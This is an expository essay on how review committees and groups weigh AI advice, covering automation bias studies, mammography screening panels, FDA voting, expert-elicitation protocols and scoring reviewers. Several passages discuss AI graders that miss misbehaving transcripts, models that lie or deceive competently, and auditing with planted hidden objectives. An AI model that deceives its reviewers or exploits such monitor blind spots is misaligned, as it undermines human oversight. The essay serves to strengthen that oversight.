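In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) studied groups that had to discuss each case. They recruited 326 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to predict whether defendants from Broward County, Florida, would reoffend within two years. Participants saw eight facts about each defendant, such as age, race and criminal record, along with a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial algorithm that several American states have used.

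Participants first practised on eight cases and learned the true outcome of each, so they could see that the algorithm was right about only five. They then judged six more defendants, earning $0.40 for each correct answer. Of the 326 participants, 93 worked alone. The other 233 formed 92 groups of two or three, which talked in a chatroom and had to agree on every prediction.

| | Individuals | Groups |
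|---|---|---|
| Followed the algorithm | 60% | 73% |
| Followed it when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected it when it was right | 37% | 24% |
| Predicted correctly | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups relied on the algorithm significantly more than individuals did, but the difference in accuracy was small enough to be due to chance. Groups were 13 points more likely to follow good advice and 15 points more likely to follow bad advice. The algorithm was correct for 56.7% of the defendants in the pool, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. At these rates, groups would be more accurate than individuals whenever the algorithm is right more than about 54% of the time.

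Groups' higher overall accuracy could mislead a safety committee. Suppose the same rates applied to an AI adviser that is right in 95% of 2,000 cases. Groups would decide about 1,476 cases correctly and individuals about 1,244, but groups would accept 68 of the adviser's 100 mistakes, compared with 53 for individuals. If those mistakes are dangerous systems that the adviser called safe, groups would clear more of them than individuals would. People would probably rely even more on a better adviser, which would widen the gap in correct decisions but let more mistakes through.

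The way the group chats opened may have given the algorithm influence. A bot started every chat by stating the algorithm's prediction, and the chat logs include many groups that began by saying whether they agreed with it. A committee chair can have a similar effect by announcing a preference before anyone else has spoken. But individuals also saw the prediction before deciding, so seeing it early cannot by itself explain why groups followed it more.

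The algorithm also served as a tiebreaker. One group disagreed about a man who had stolen a car, until a member wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." The member who had leaned the other way was unsure and gave in. Other participants mentioned the algorithm's prediction to support their view, or reposted it so the group would not forget it.

Letting an AI break a tie can be sensible. Suppose two reviewers and an AI are each right 70% of the time and err independently. If the AI decides only when the reviewers disagree, the final answer is right 78% of the time, compared with 70% if they toss a coin. Most of this gain depends on the reviewers making up their minds before they see the AI's answer. If each of them copies the AI half the time, the figure falls to 72%, because the AI has already swayed the opinions it is meant to decide between. A tie is also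 a sign that the case is hard, and a safety committee can respond by ordering another test.

Groups sometimes overruled the algorithm. In one group, a member disagreed with it because the defendant had only one earlier offence, committed as a juvenile, and the others quickly agreed. Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups follow the algorithm when everyone has a weak opinion and reject it when someone has a strong one. They based this on the logs and did not test it.

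Groups whose members thought differently relied on the algorithm less. Before the experiment, participants had made some predictions alone, which showed how a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge affected their answers. In 13 groups, every pair of members leaned in opposite directions on at least one of these factors. Those diverse groups followed the algorithm 60% of the time, compared with 75% for the other 79, but they were no more accurate. When two defendants differed only in race, the diverse groups tended to predict that the Black defendant was less likely to reoffend, while the other groups treated the two much alike. The result may partly reflect group size, because a group of three counted as diverse only if all three pairs of members differed in this way, which made it easier for groups of two to qualify.

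Groups had some advantages over individuals, including a smaller racial gap in accuracy. Individuals were right about 62.4% of white defendants and 48.4% of Black defendants, while groups were right about 58.7% and 56.9%. The gap narrowed mostly because groups judged Black defendants more accurately, but also because they judged white defendants somewhat less accurately. Groups were more confident than individuals when they correctly rejected the algorithm (4.09 out of 5, compared with 3.81). They also gave the algorithm more of the credit for correct decisions, but no more of the blame for wrong ones.

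The participants were anonymous strangers with little expertise who met once and communicated only by typing. They had good reason to want help, since people in a pilot study without the algorithm were right only 47.5% of the time. An expert committee would have more knowledge to draw on when challenging an AI. But the AI would usually be much more accurate than COMPAS, so the members would get less practice at spotting its errors.

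### Advice before or after discussion

A committee can discuss a question before or after it sees the AI's answer. *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, by Natali, Marconi and colleagues, compared the two orders by giving students 19 logic puzzles and a simulated chatbot with prepared answers. Thirteen of the answers were right, including the first nine, which gave the students time to start trusting the chatbot.

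All the students first wrote down their own answers. Then 22 of them worked alone with the chatbot, and the rest worked in teams of four. "AI-first" teams saw its advice and discussed the puzzle for two minutes. "Group-first" teams discussed it for one minute and chose an answer, then saw the advice and had another minute to reconsider.

| | Members' own answers, combined | After discussion without AI | Final answer |
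|---|---|---|---|
| AI-first teams | 58% correct | Not tested | 79% correct |
| Group-first teams | 50% correct | 58% correct | 75% correct |
| Individuals with AI | Not reported | Not applicable | 69% correct |

The AI-first teams finished four points ahead, but they had started eight points ahead and had twice as long to consider the advice. There were also far too few teams to show which order is better. Natali and colleagues write that there were six, though their statistics imply seven, three AI-first and four group-first.

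The order did seem to affect the kind of mistake teams made. Group-first teams were less likely to give up a correct answer because of bad advice, but more likely to keep a wrong answer when the advice was right. Going group-first would suit a committee that mainly worries about an AI wrongly calling a system safe, as long as the members had spotted the danger themselves.

Natali and colleagues conclude that discussion with peers is still the most powerful way to improve people's performance, but their group-first results do not clearly support this. Errors in the group-first teams fell from 38 to 32 after discussion, then to 19 after a minute with the AI's advice. The teams could keep talking during that minute, so discussion may also have contributed to the second drop.

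Teams in this experiment showed less automation bias than individuals, the opposite of what Chiang and colleagues found. One possible reason is that everyone had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. Another is that a person who solves a logic puzzle can usually show the others why the answer is right, whereas nobody can prove that a defendant will reoffend. The studies also measured bias differently. Natali and colleagues counted correct answers that people abandoned after bad advice, while Chiang and colleagues counted every agreement with a wrong prediction, even when people would have made the same mistake without the AI.

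Judging an AI system involves both kinds of question. A reviewer can show colleagues a transcript in which a model lies, so one member who notices the lie may be enough to overrule an AI that missed it. Predicting whether a model will misbehave after release is more like predicting whether a person will reoffend, and a committee may be more tempted to defer to an AI's estimate.

### Screening panels that distrust the AI

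The ScreenTrustCAD trial studied radiologists doing their own job, screening 54,991 women for breast cancer. Two radiologists and an AI each examined the mammograms. If any of them flagged a mammogram, radiologists held a consensus discussion to decide whether to recall the woman for further tests.

The panels treated flags very differently depending on their source. The recall rates below come from AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*. The shares of recalled women who had cancer come from two other trade publications, Radiology Business (*Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*) and Diagnostic Imaging (*AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*). Multiplying the two gives the last column.

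| Who flagged the mammogram | Women recalled | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |

Panels were three times as likely to recall a woman when one radiologist had flagged her as when only the AI had, yet the AI's flags led to the detection of twice as many cancers per 1,000 flags. This comparison alone does not prove that the panels were wrong, because they may have picked out the few obvious cancers among the AI's flags and correctly dismissed the rest. That would also produce a high share of cancer among the women they recalled.

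The last two rows are harder to explain away. At least 97 of every 1,000 women flagged by both the AI and one radiologist had cancer, but panels recalled a smaller share of these women than of those flagged by two radiologists. Unless the panels missed a great many cancers among the women two radiologists had flagged, they gave the AI's opinion too little weight compared with a colleague's.

A study that follows women for years can show which dismissed AI alarms were correct. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) did this with British health service records. cancer.fr's *Dépistage, diagnostic, pronostic* (2026) summarises the results for 50,000 women, of whom 8,732 had mammograms that needed arbitration, a further decision when the first readings conflict. The arbitrators overruled many false alarms from the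 AI. They also overruled some correct warnings, in women whose cancer appeared before the next screening or was found at it.

Another 2026 study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, used an AI to flag extra mammograms for senior readers. They recalled only 55 of 1,345 women, and 11 of those had cancer. About 90% of the extra reviews took no longer than an ordinary reading, which averages 59 seconds. The study treats this as a sign that the readers could assess the AI critically and overrule it quickly. That seems plausible, since the readers made over half of the dismissals after comparing the image with earlier mammograms, but readers who dismissed the AI's flags out of habit would also be quick.

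Radiologists may trust the AI less than Chiang's online workers did because they can read the image themselves. Also, when only the AI flags a mammogram, two colleagues have already judged it normal, so following the AI means overruling both of them. In Chiang's chatrooms, by contrast, following the algorithm was the easiest way to end an argument.

AI can also give panels more work even when it saves time overall. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, replacing one of two human readers with an AI would have cut total reading time by 32% but increased the number of arbitration readings by 60%. A company that uses AI to screen safety evidence might similarly need fewer people to read transcripts but a larger number of senior people to settle disputes.

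### When a model selects what reviewers read

Reviewers of AI systems increasingly see evidence already graded by a model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes one Claude model grading transcripts and researchers reading those it flagged. This lets researchers test many more conversations than people could read, but it gives them less protection against the model's errors than the radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD had. In that study, two people looked at every mammogram, regardless of the AI's assessment.

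Researchers who read only the transcripts that an AI grader flags can correct its false alarms but not its misses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain serious misbehaviour, and that the grader flags 80 of those 100 and 2% of the harmless transcripts. The researchers then read 278 transcripts. Even if they judge every one correctly and clear the 198 false alarms, they won't see the 20 bad transcripts that the grader didn't flag.

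In Skitka's terms, the researchers have removed the risk of commission errors but not the risk of omission errors. Adding people to the committee does not help if they all read the same 278 transcripts. Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts helps, but only a little when misses are rare. In this example, a random sample of 300 would have about a 46% chance of including at least one of the 20 misses.

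The grader may also consistently miss certain behaviour if it is related to the model under review, because similar training can lead both to treat that behaviour as acceptable. The flagged transcripts will then contain almost none of it, and a committee could mistake its absence for evidence that the behaviour is rare. Using a grader from another developer might reduce this problem, though models from different companies can also share tendencies.

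Even when people can check an AI's answer, they often fail to improve on it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested individuals rather than groups, using hard questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In the first study, 192 people answered four questions alone and again after talking to a language model. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but the model was right 75% of the time when asked directly, so they would have done better to copy its answers.

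Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which is similar to using an AI as devil's advocate. They were more accurate than the others when the model's own answer was wrong. But they were not significantly more accurate overall, and the benefit appeared in an analysis that Recchia and colleagues had not planned.

The second study gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they read the model's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received research questions that the model had written to help them check its work. Freelancers who got this help were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't and 75% for the model. In both groups, research made people more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones.

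Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A committee that expects its grader to be right would be prone to the same bias. Several members might each spend 20 minutes checking and all become more certain of the same mistake.

In 72 conversations in the first study, the participant reached the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues found that in 40 of these, the participant had drawn out contradictions, combined information from different questions, or both. In another 20, the model had given the right answer in the conversation itself. Reviewers can use the same technique on an AI grader by asking about one transcript in several separate conversations and looking for conflicting answers. But this would not expose a model that is consistently wrong or that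 deceives competently.

### What the EU requires of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to enable the people overseeing those systems to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that it is the only psychological bias the Act names, and that to their knowledge no earlier EU law had explicitly mentioned a cognitive bias.

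When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, this duty was to apply from 2 August 2026 to listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and biometric identification, and from 2 August 2027 to AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so a company should check whether the change covers its system. Grading safety transcripts inside an AI developer is not a listed high-risk use, so Article 14 would not normally cover the researchers who read what a Claude model flags.

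Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that awareness is enough. They fear that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to include a warning, and argue that regulators should interpret it as requiring measures that reduce automation bias. The Act also places the duty on the provider, although the organisation that uses the system controls many causes of the bias, such as heavy workloads and poor training. That organisation must assign competent, trained overseers, but the Act does not explicitly require it to address automation bias.

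Enforcement would also be difficult, because a single wrong decision cannot show that the overseer relied too much on the machine, and for many decisions nobody knows the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on experts, who could look for signs such as decisions made too quickly. They also warn that a provider could teach overseers to be so distrustful that they reject good advice, as the screening panels sometimes did.

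Skitka's experiment tested whether teaching people about automation bias reduces it. Students who learned about the bias and how to avoid it obeyed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions (43%), compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions, or adding the word "Verify" to each one, made no significant difference. None of these measures reduced the number of events that students missed when the aid failed to announce them, the error that most resembles a bad transcript the grader never flags.

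The Act requires more than awareness for one use, identifying people with remote biometric systems such as face recognition. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, so each of them in effect has a veto. If each would confirm 20% of false matches, and their errors are independent, both will confirm only 4%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both have seen the system's confidence score, the figure rises to 12%.

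Most of the benefit therefore depends on how separate the two checks are. The Act's introductory text allows one of the two verifiers to be the person operating the system, who has probably already seen the match and may be inclined to believe it. EU or national law can also exempt police, border and asylum authorities from the two-person rule where the rule is judged disproportionate, although a false match by one of these authorities could lead to an arrest or deportation.

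## Which changes to group procedure have been tested

The two changes with the best evidence are having members vote at the same moment and having them write down private estimates before anyone speaks. Both are easy to adopt and keep members' judgments separate for longer. A second check on a face-recognition match is also useful because it is a separate judgment. The evidence on appointing someone to object is mixed. Forecasting methods work well on questions that are settled within months, but review committees mostly worry about failures that are rare or take years to appear. Researchers have tried some of these procedures on questions about AI, usually without any way to check the answers.

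### Voting at the same time

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice on its hardest drug and device applications. Until mid-2007, members voted aloud in turn, so later voters knew how earlier ones had voted. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, the member called on first said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." Since the 2007 change, members have voted simultaneously, at first by raising their hands and later electronically, and have explained their votes afterwards.

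Three studies compare votes before and after the change. The earliest is *Public and Oral Voting in FDAs’ Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010). *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) used a much larger set of drug votes, and *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* (Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou) analysed full transcripts of 563 meetings.

| Study | Questions voted on | Unanimous when voting in turn | Unanimous when voting together |
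|---|---|---|---|
| Urfalino and Costa | 121 | 45% | 36% |
| Newham and Midjord | 813 | 48% | 29% |
| Chan and Markou | 1,091 | 45% | 26% |

Unanimity fell in all three. After adjusting for differences between the meetings, Chan and Markou estimate that it fell from 45% to 32%. Most of the agreement was probably genuine, since the share of votes with a majority of at least 75% hardly changed in Urfalino and Costa's sample, going from 69% to 71%.

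Members who vote alike may be copying each other or may have read the same data. To separate the two, Newham and Midjord built a statistical model that uses the order of the votes. They estimate that about half of the members were willing to let earlier votes influence them, but that this changed only about 9% of the votes cast in turn. In a simulation where the evidence initially favoured neither side, copying raised the share of unanimous outcomes from 9% to 25%. Because a single dissenting vote breaks unanimity, a few changed votes can make a committee look far more united.

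Temporary members were more willing than regular ones to follow earlier votes (55% compared with 38%). A company that invites an outside specialist to one review might therefore get less independence than it expects if the specialist votes last. False unanimity can also affect the final decision, since the FDA followed 97% of unanimous recommendations and 82% of those with only a majority.

Chan and Markou think the bigger benefit came before the vote. Members who cannot see the specialists' votes before casting their own have to find out what the specialists know during the discussion. After 2007, meetings covered more varied topics, members spoke for more equal lengths of time, and the share of questions addressed to another member by name rose from 8.0% to 9.9%. The wider range of topics statistically accounts for about half of the fall in unanimity.

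The recommendations may also have become more accurate. Among drugs that a committee recommended and the FDA approved, 6 of 70 (8.6%) later left the market for safety or efficacy reasons under the old procedure, compared with 5 of 145 (3.4%) under the new one. Among drugs approved without the FDA's most serious safety warning, the share that later received it fell from 33% to 9%. The committees' approval rate rose slightly, so they did not achieve this by rejecting more drugs. But the difference in withdrawals is not statistically significant after adjusting for how long each drug had been on the market. All the committees switched at once, so there was no control group, and the FDA was tightening its rules on conflicts of interest in the same period.

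Urfalino and Costa noticed another problem with voting aloud: members could attach conditions. In February 2005 a joint committee voted 17 to 15 that Vioxx, which its maker had withdrawn, could return to the market. Four of the 17 had given answers like "Yes, but only for children", which the official result counted as plain yes votes. Without them the vote would have been 13 to 15. The FDA did not bring the drug back. Anthropic's summary of its staff survey similarly counted a missing answer as a "no". Members who vote by pressing a button can't attach conditions, and the abstention rate rose from 0.5% to 4% after the switch to buttons.

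A simultaneous vote does not remove the influence of whoever speaks first. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined split votes on one device panel between 1997 and 2005, when the panel used both sequential and simultaneous voting. Members whose seats made them speak later were more often in the minority, even when everyone voted at once. One explanation is that early speakers persuade some of those who follow, so the majority forms around them. A chair could vary the speaking order or ask for written views first.

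Simultaneous voting takes almost no extra effort. Nobody appears to have compared it with voting in turn for decisions about AI systems, but the reasons for using it apply at least as strongly inside a company as at the FDA, whose advisers do not work for the agency. A member of a company's internal safety committee may have to vote after hearing from their own manager.

### Writing down an estimate before anyone speaks

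If members estimate a risk privately before the discussion, each starts with a view that the other members haven't influenced. The best-known procedure of this kind is Delphi, in which each expert sends a mediator an estimate and the reasons for it. The mediator returns a summary of the estimates and reasons without names, and the experts revise their estimates. After one or more rounds, the mediator combines the final estimates.

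IDEA is a variant that lets the experts talk to each other. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate, and Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, describe the steps:

1. Each expert studies the question alone and privately gives a lower bound, an upper bound, a best estimate, and their confidence that the truth lies between the bounds.
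2. A facilitator shows the group all the estimates. The experts compare evidence, look for reasons they might be wrong, and check that they have understood the question in the same way.
3. Each expert privately gives a second estimate, which may be the same as the first.
4. The organiser combines the second estimates mathematically, so nobody has to agree to a joint figure.

In a hypothetical example of this procedure, five members of a review committee estimate the chance that a model will cause a serious failure within a year of release.

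| Member | First estimate | What changes in the discussion | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | Learns that the safeguards were tested only in English | 8% |
| B | 5% | Learns the same | 10% |
| C | 10% | Learns the same | 15% |
| D | 20% | Already knew, and tells the others | 20% |
| E | 40% | Had been counting minor failures as serious | 15% |

The average falls from 15.4% to 13.6%, while the median (the middle estimate) rises from 10% to 15%. If the company's limit were 12%, the model would have passed on the median of the first estimates but failed on their average, so the committee should choose its method before seeing any numbers. The second estimates exceed the limit either way. They are also closer together, but that alone would prove little, because the students in Lorenz's experiment converged without becoming clearly more accurate. These members, however, can explain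 why they changed their estimates, since three learned a fact and one had misread the question.

*Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023) is the most informative test, and it used questions with known answers. Five groups of five people, mostly early-career psychology researchers, estimated the chance that each of 25 published findings had held up when other scientists repeated the study. After discussion, 254 individual estimates had moved closer to the truth, 121 had moved further away, and 250 were unchanged. The improvements averaged 13 percentage points and the errors introduced averaged 11, so across all estimates the average gain was only about three points. The averaged estimates were on the right side of 50% for 84% of the findings.

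Hemming and colleagues found a similar pattern when eight groups predicted conditions on the Great Barrier Reef. Of 44 people who changed a best estimate, 36 became more accurate overall. The groups' combined estimates benefited less, improving only about half the time when they changed, because averaging had already cancelled many individual errors. However, the groups became better at expressing uncertainty. Their ranges were meant to contain the true value 80% of the time, and for the typical group, the share that did so rose from 69% to 77%.

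Some of the largest corrections to the reef estimates came from clearing up misunderstandings. One participant had predicted 60 crown-of-thorns starfish per two-minute survey and changed this to 0.6 during the discussion. The true figure was 0.14. If a committee never compares its members' private estimates, it might not notice that one of them is answering a different question.

Neither experiment included people who revised their answers without any discussion, so some of the improvement may come from thinking again. The procedure also takes time. Wintle's groups spent about half an hour on each finding, and the reef exercise, run by email, took five weeks, though Hemming and colleagues think a two-day workshop could replace it. A committee could find half an hour for each of its three or four main questions about a model, but not for every test result.

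Researchers have used IDEA to estimate risks from AI. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), cybersecurity experts saw the hardest test task that a hypothetical model could solve, then estimated the chance that a criminal group with access to that model would succeed in developing and using malware. Repeating the question with harder tasks links test scores to a real-world risk.

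*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) covers nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. It divides each risk into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. This shows where experts disagree. A 16-fold difference between two experts' totals, for example, could come from one giving twice the other's estimate for each of the four numbers. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), uses the median of the experts' first estimates to limit the effect of extreme answers, and does not ask them to reach consensus.

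These projects show that experts can answer such questions, but not that they answer them accurately, since nobody knows the true risk. The same problem affects *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which replaces both the experts and the mediator with language models. Such a panel is quick, and researchers can rerun it after changing one piece of evidence to see how much the estimate moves. But if one model plays all the experts, their errors are likely to be highly correlated, and a second round will not add information that the model lacks.

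### Averaging several small discussions

A company with twenty suitable reviewers could put them all in one meeting, collect twenty separate estimates, or divide them into four groups of five and average the groups' answers. The last option can be the most accurate. Discussion lets reviewers correct a misreading or reject an absurd guess. Each group may still go wrong in its own way, perhaps because one person was persuasive, but averaging the groups' answers cancels some of those mistakes.

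Joaquin Navajas and colleagues tested small-group discussion in a study published in 2018, with 5,180 people at a live event in Buenos Aires. Participants answered general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, first alone and then in groups of five that had to agree on an answer. The average of four group answers was more accurate than the average of the thousands of individual first answers. The experiment did not include one large discussion, so the argument for several small groups over a single meeting of twenty still depends on reasoning.

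Suppose the twenty reviewers estimate how many of 100 hidden prompts will get a harmful answer. Working alone, they overestimate by 10 on average because many misunderstand "harmful", and their estimates have a standard deviation of 20. Discussion reduces the average overestimate to 4, but the group's answer varies from one discussion to another, with a standard deviation of 10.

| Procedure | Shared error | Scatter of the final figure | Typical error |
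|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 20 private estimates | 10 | 4.5 | 11.0 |
| One discussion among all 20 | 4 | 10 | 10.8 |
| Average of four discussions among five | 4 | 5 | 6.4 |

The typical error is the square root of the sum of the squared shared error and the squared scatter. Averaging the four groups helps less if they make similar mistakes. If the scatter were correlated at 0.5 between any two groups, perhaps because all four had read the same briefing, the typical error of their average would rise from 6.4 to 8.9.

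Adding people to a group may not make its estimates much more accurate. In the reef study, Hemming and colleagues pooled the final estimates of all 58 participants, and the result was no more accurate than that of an average group of five to nine.

Averaging also works poorly when only one group finds a fault. If that group finds a serious defect and puts the chance of failure at 80%, while three groups that missed it put it at 5%, the average is about 24%. The groups should therefore exchange evidence before giving their final estimates, even though this makes them less independent. Using four groups also requires four times as many reviewers and lets more people see an unreleased model. Navajas's result came from questions such as the height of a tower. It has apparently not been tested on judgments about AI systems, which would give reviewers far more to discuss.

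### Appointing someone to object

To ensure that someone raises objections, a committee can ask one member to play devil's advocate and argue against the majority, whatever that member believes. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups produced more and better ideas when someone sincerely disagreed with them than when someone played devil's advocate. In related work, people who heard a devil's advocate tended to think of further arguments for their original position.

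Members have good reason to discount an objection from someone assigned to object. If a sincere reviewer objects to 40% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, an objection is four times as likely when the model is unsafe, so it is evidence even before the reviewer explains it. A devil's advocate objects to every model, so the others can learn only from the content of the objection, not from the fact that it was made.

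Chiang and colleagues had earlier found that groups followed a weak algorithm more than individuals did. In 2024 they tested a language model as devil's advocate in groups that made decisions with the help of an AI's recommendation. The language model argued against that recommendation in some groups and against the majority's opinion in others. Only some versions could reply to the group. The results suggested that arguing against the recommendation can help groups judge better when to rely on the AI. Participants generally did not find the task much more work, and they rated the versions that could reply as more cooperative and of higher quality.

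These results are compatible, because Nemeth compared role-play with sincere dissent, while Chiang and colleagues compared it with having no devil's advocate. An artificial objector may well be better than none and worse than a colleague who has found a real problem. A language model also has no career to protect and can easily object in every meeting. But, like an AI grader, it may share blind spots with the system under review.

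A company can make assigned criticism more informative by letting the critic conclude that there is little to criticise. The dissent report in OpenAI's training guidelines works somewhat like this, because its writer must also estimate the risk. If a writer often gives low estimates, a high one is evidence that the risk is serious. OpenAI has not published results on whether these reports change decisions.

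### Training, teams and scores

The strongest evidence that people can learn to estimate probabilities better comes from a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers estimated the chances of events such as elections and military clashes, most of which had a clear outcome within months. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned some of the volunteers to training or to teams.

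The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average of (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Less than an hour of training, which included advice to start from how often similar events had happened, improved scores by 6% to 11%. Forecasters in teams did better than those working alone, and the researchers improved results further by putting the top 2% of forecasters in elite teams.

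A safety committee could easily copy the training and the teams, but to identify its best forecasters it needs many questions with known answers. Wintle and colleagues chose 25 findings partly because Brier scores are unstable when people answer fewer than 20 yes-or-no questions. Without scores, a company has to rely on reputation, but in the Great Barrier Reef study, the most accurate participants were not the ones whom colleagues had recommended. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy in that study.

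Discussion also achieves much less when the answer won't be known for decades. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. According to its 2024 report, the worried participants, all experts in the subject, put the chance at 20%. The sceptics, mostly forecasters with excellent records on other questions, put it at 0.12%. The two groups spent weeks reading, debating and looking for the sources of their disagreement, but neither moved much towards the other.

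The institute also asked which developments by 2030 would do most to change their minds. On average, learning the answer to one of the best of these questions would narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. The two sides were much closer on a broader set of harms over the next thousand years, to which the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the worried group 40%. They evidently disagreed more about how soon and in what form AI could do great damage than about whether it could.

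In the reef study, many people changed their estimates because they had misread a question or missed a fact, errors that discussion can quickly correct. The participants in the AI debates understood each other's arguments but had different general expectations about how technology and society develop. A review committee will have both kinds of disagreement. It can expect discussion to settle what a test measured, but if members disagree about how dangerous AI will be in ten years, it should report the range of estimates rather than prolong the meeting in the hope of agreement. The debates took place in 2023, and progress in AI since then may have changed some participants' views.

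### Scoring a committee when failures are rare

Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely or less severe. That is the right goal, but a committee can seldom tell whether it has met it. Suppose one in 100 models a committee reviews would cause a serious failure. One reviewer correctly gives each model a 1% chance of failing, while another always says 0.1%. After 20 reviews, there is an 82% chance that no model has failed, and in that case the second reviewer has the better Brier score despite understating the risk tenfold.

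The problem persists even at the FDA, which has good public records. Chan and Markou followed 215 approved drugs, and only 11 left the market for safety or efficacy reasons in 17 years. They could not count good drugs that committees had wrongly rejected. Failures can also come late. Trials of a gastric band for weight loss followed patients for two years, but serious complications often appeared after about ten. Some committee members had warned that two years was too short, but it took most of a decade to confirm that they were right.

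A committee could instead score reviewers' predictions about outcomes the company will soon know. Before another team runs a new test, each reviewer could estimate the model's result, or the chance that the test will reveal a particular fault. A committee could collect 25 such predictions in a few weeks, whereas 25 release decisions might take years. The scores would show which reviewers understand the models well and which are regularly overconfident. They would not show who is right about catastrophes, because a reviewer can predict test scores well and still misjudge what happens outside the tests.

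A company can also give its reviewers models with planted faults, as researchers did in the hidden-objective auditing experiment. With ten faulty models, a panel that detects 70% of faults has a 65% chance of finding at least seven, compared with about 5% for a panel that detects 40%. Ten cases are therefore enough to identify a very weak panel but not to rank two good ones. The set also needs sound models, so that false alarms count against a panel. Reviewers should not know which cases are tests, because people search harder when they expect to find something.

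Preparing these models takes skilled work, and a panel can use each one only once. A company could reduce this work by reusing real cases, such as an early version of a model whose fault was discovered later, with a panel that has not heard about it. Real cases can also include kinds of faults that nobody would have thought to plant.

When there are no outcomes to check, a company can still examine how the committee worked. In Wintle's experiment, people who gave a wider range of reasons made more accurate estimates. Chan and Markou automatically measured the variety of topics in a meeting from its transcript. A company could do the same, and also record who spoke and for how long. Chan and Markou warn against relying on any single measure, because people change their behaviour to suit it. Members who know their committee gets credit for variety can easily mention ten topics without examining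 any of them properly.
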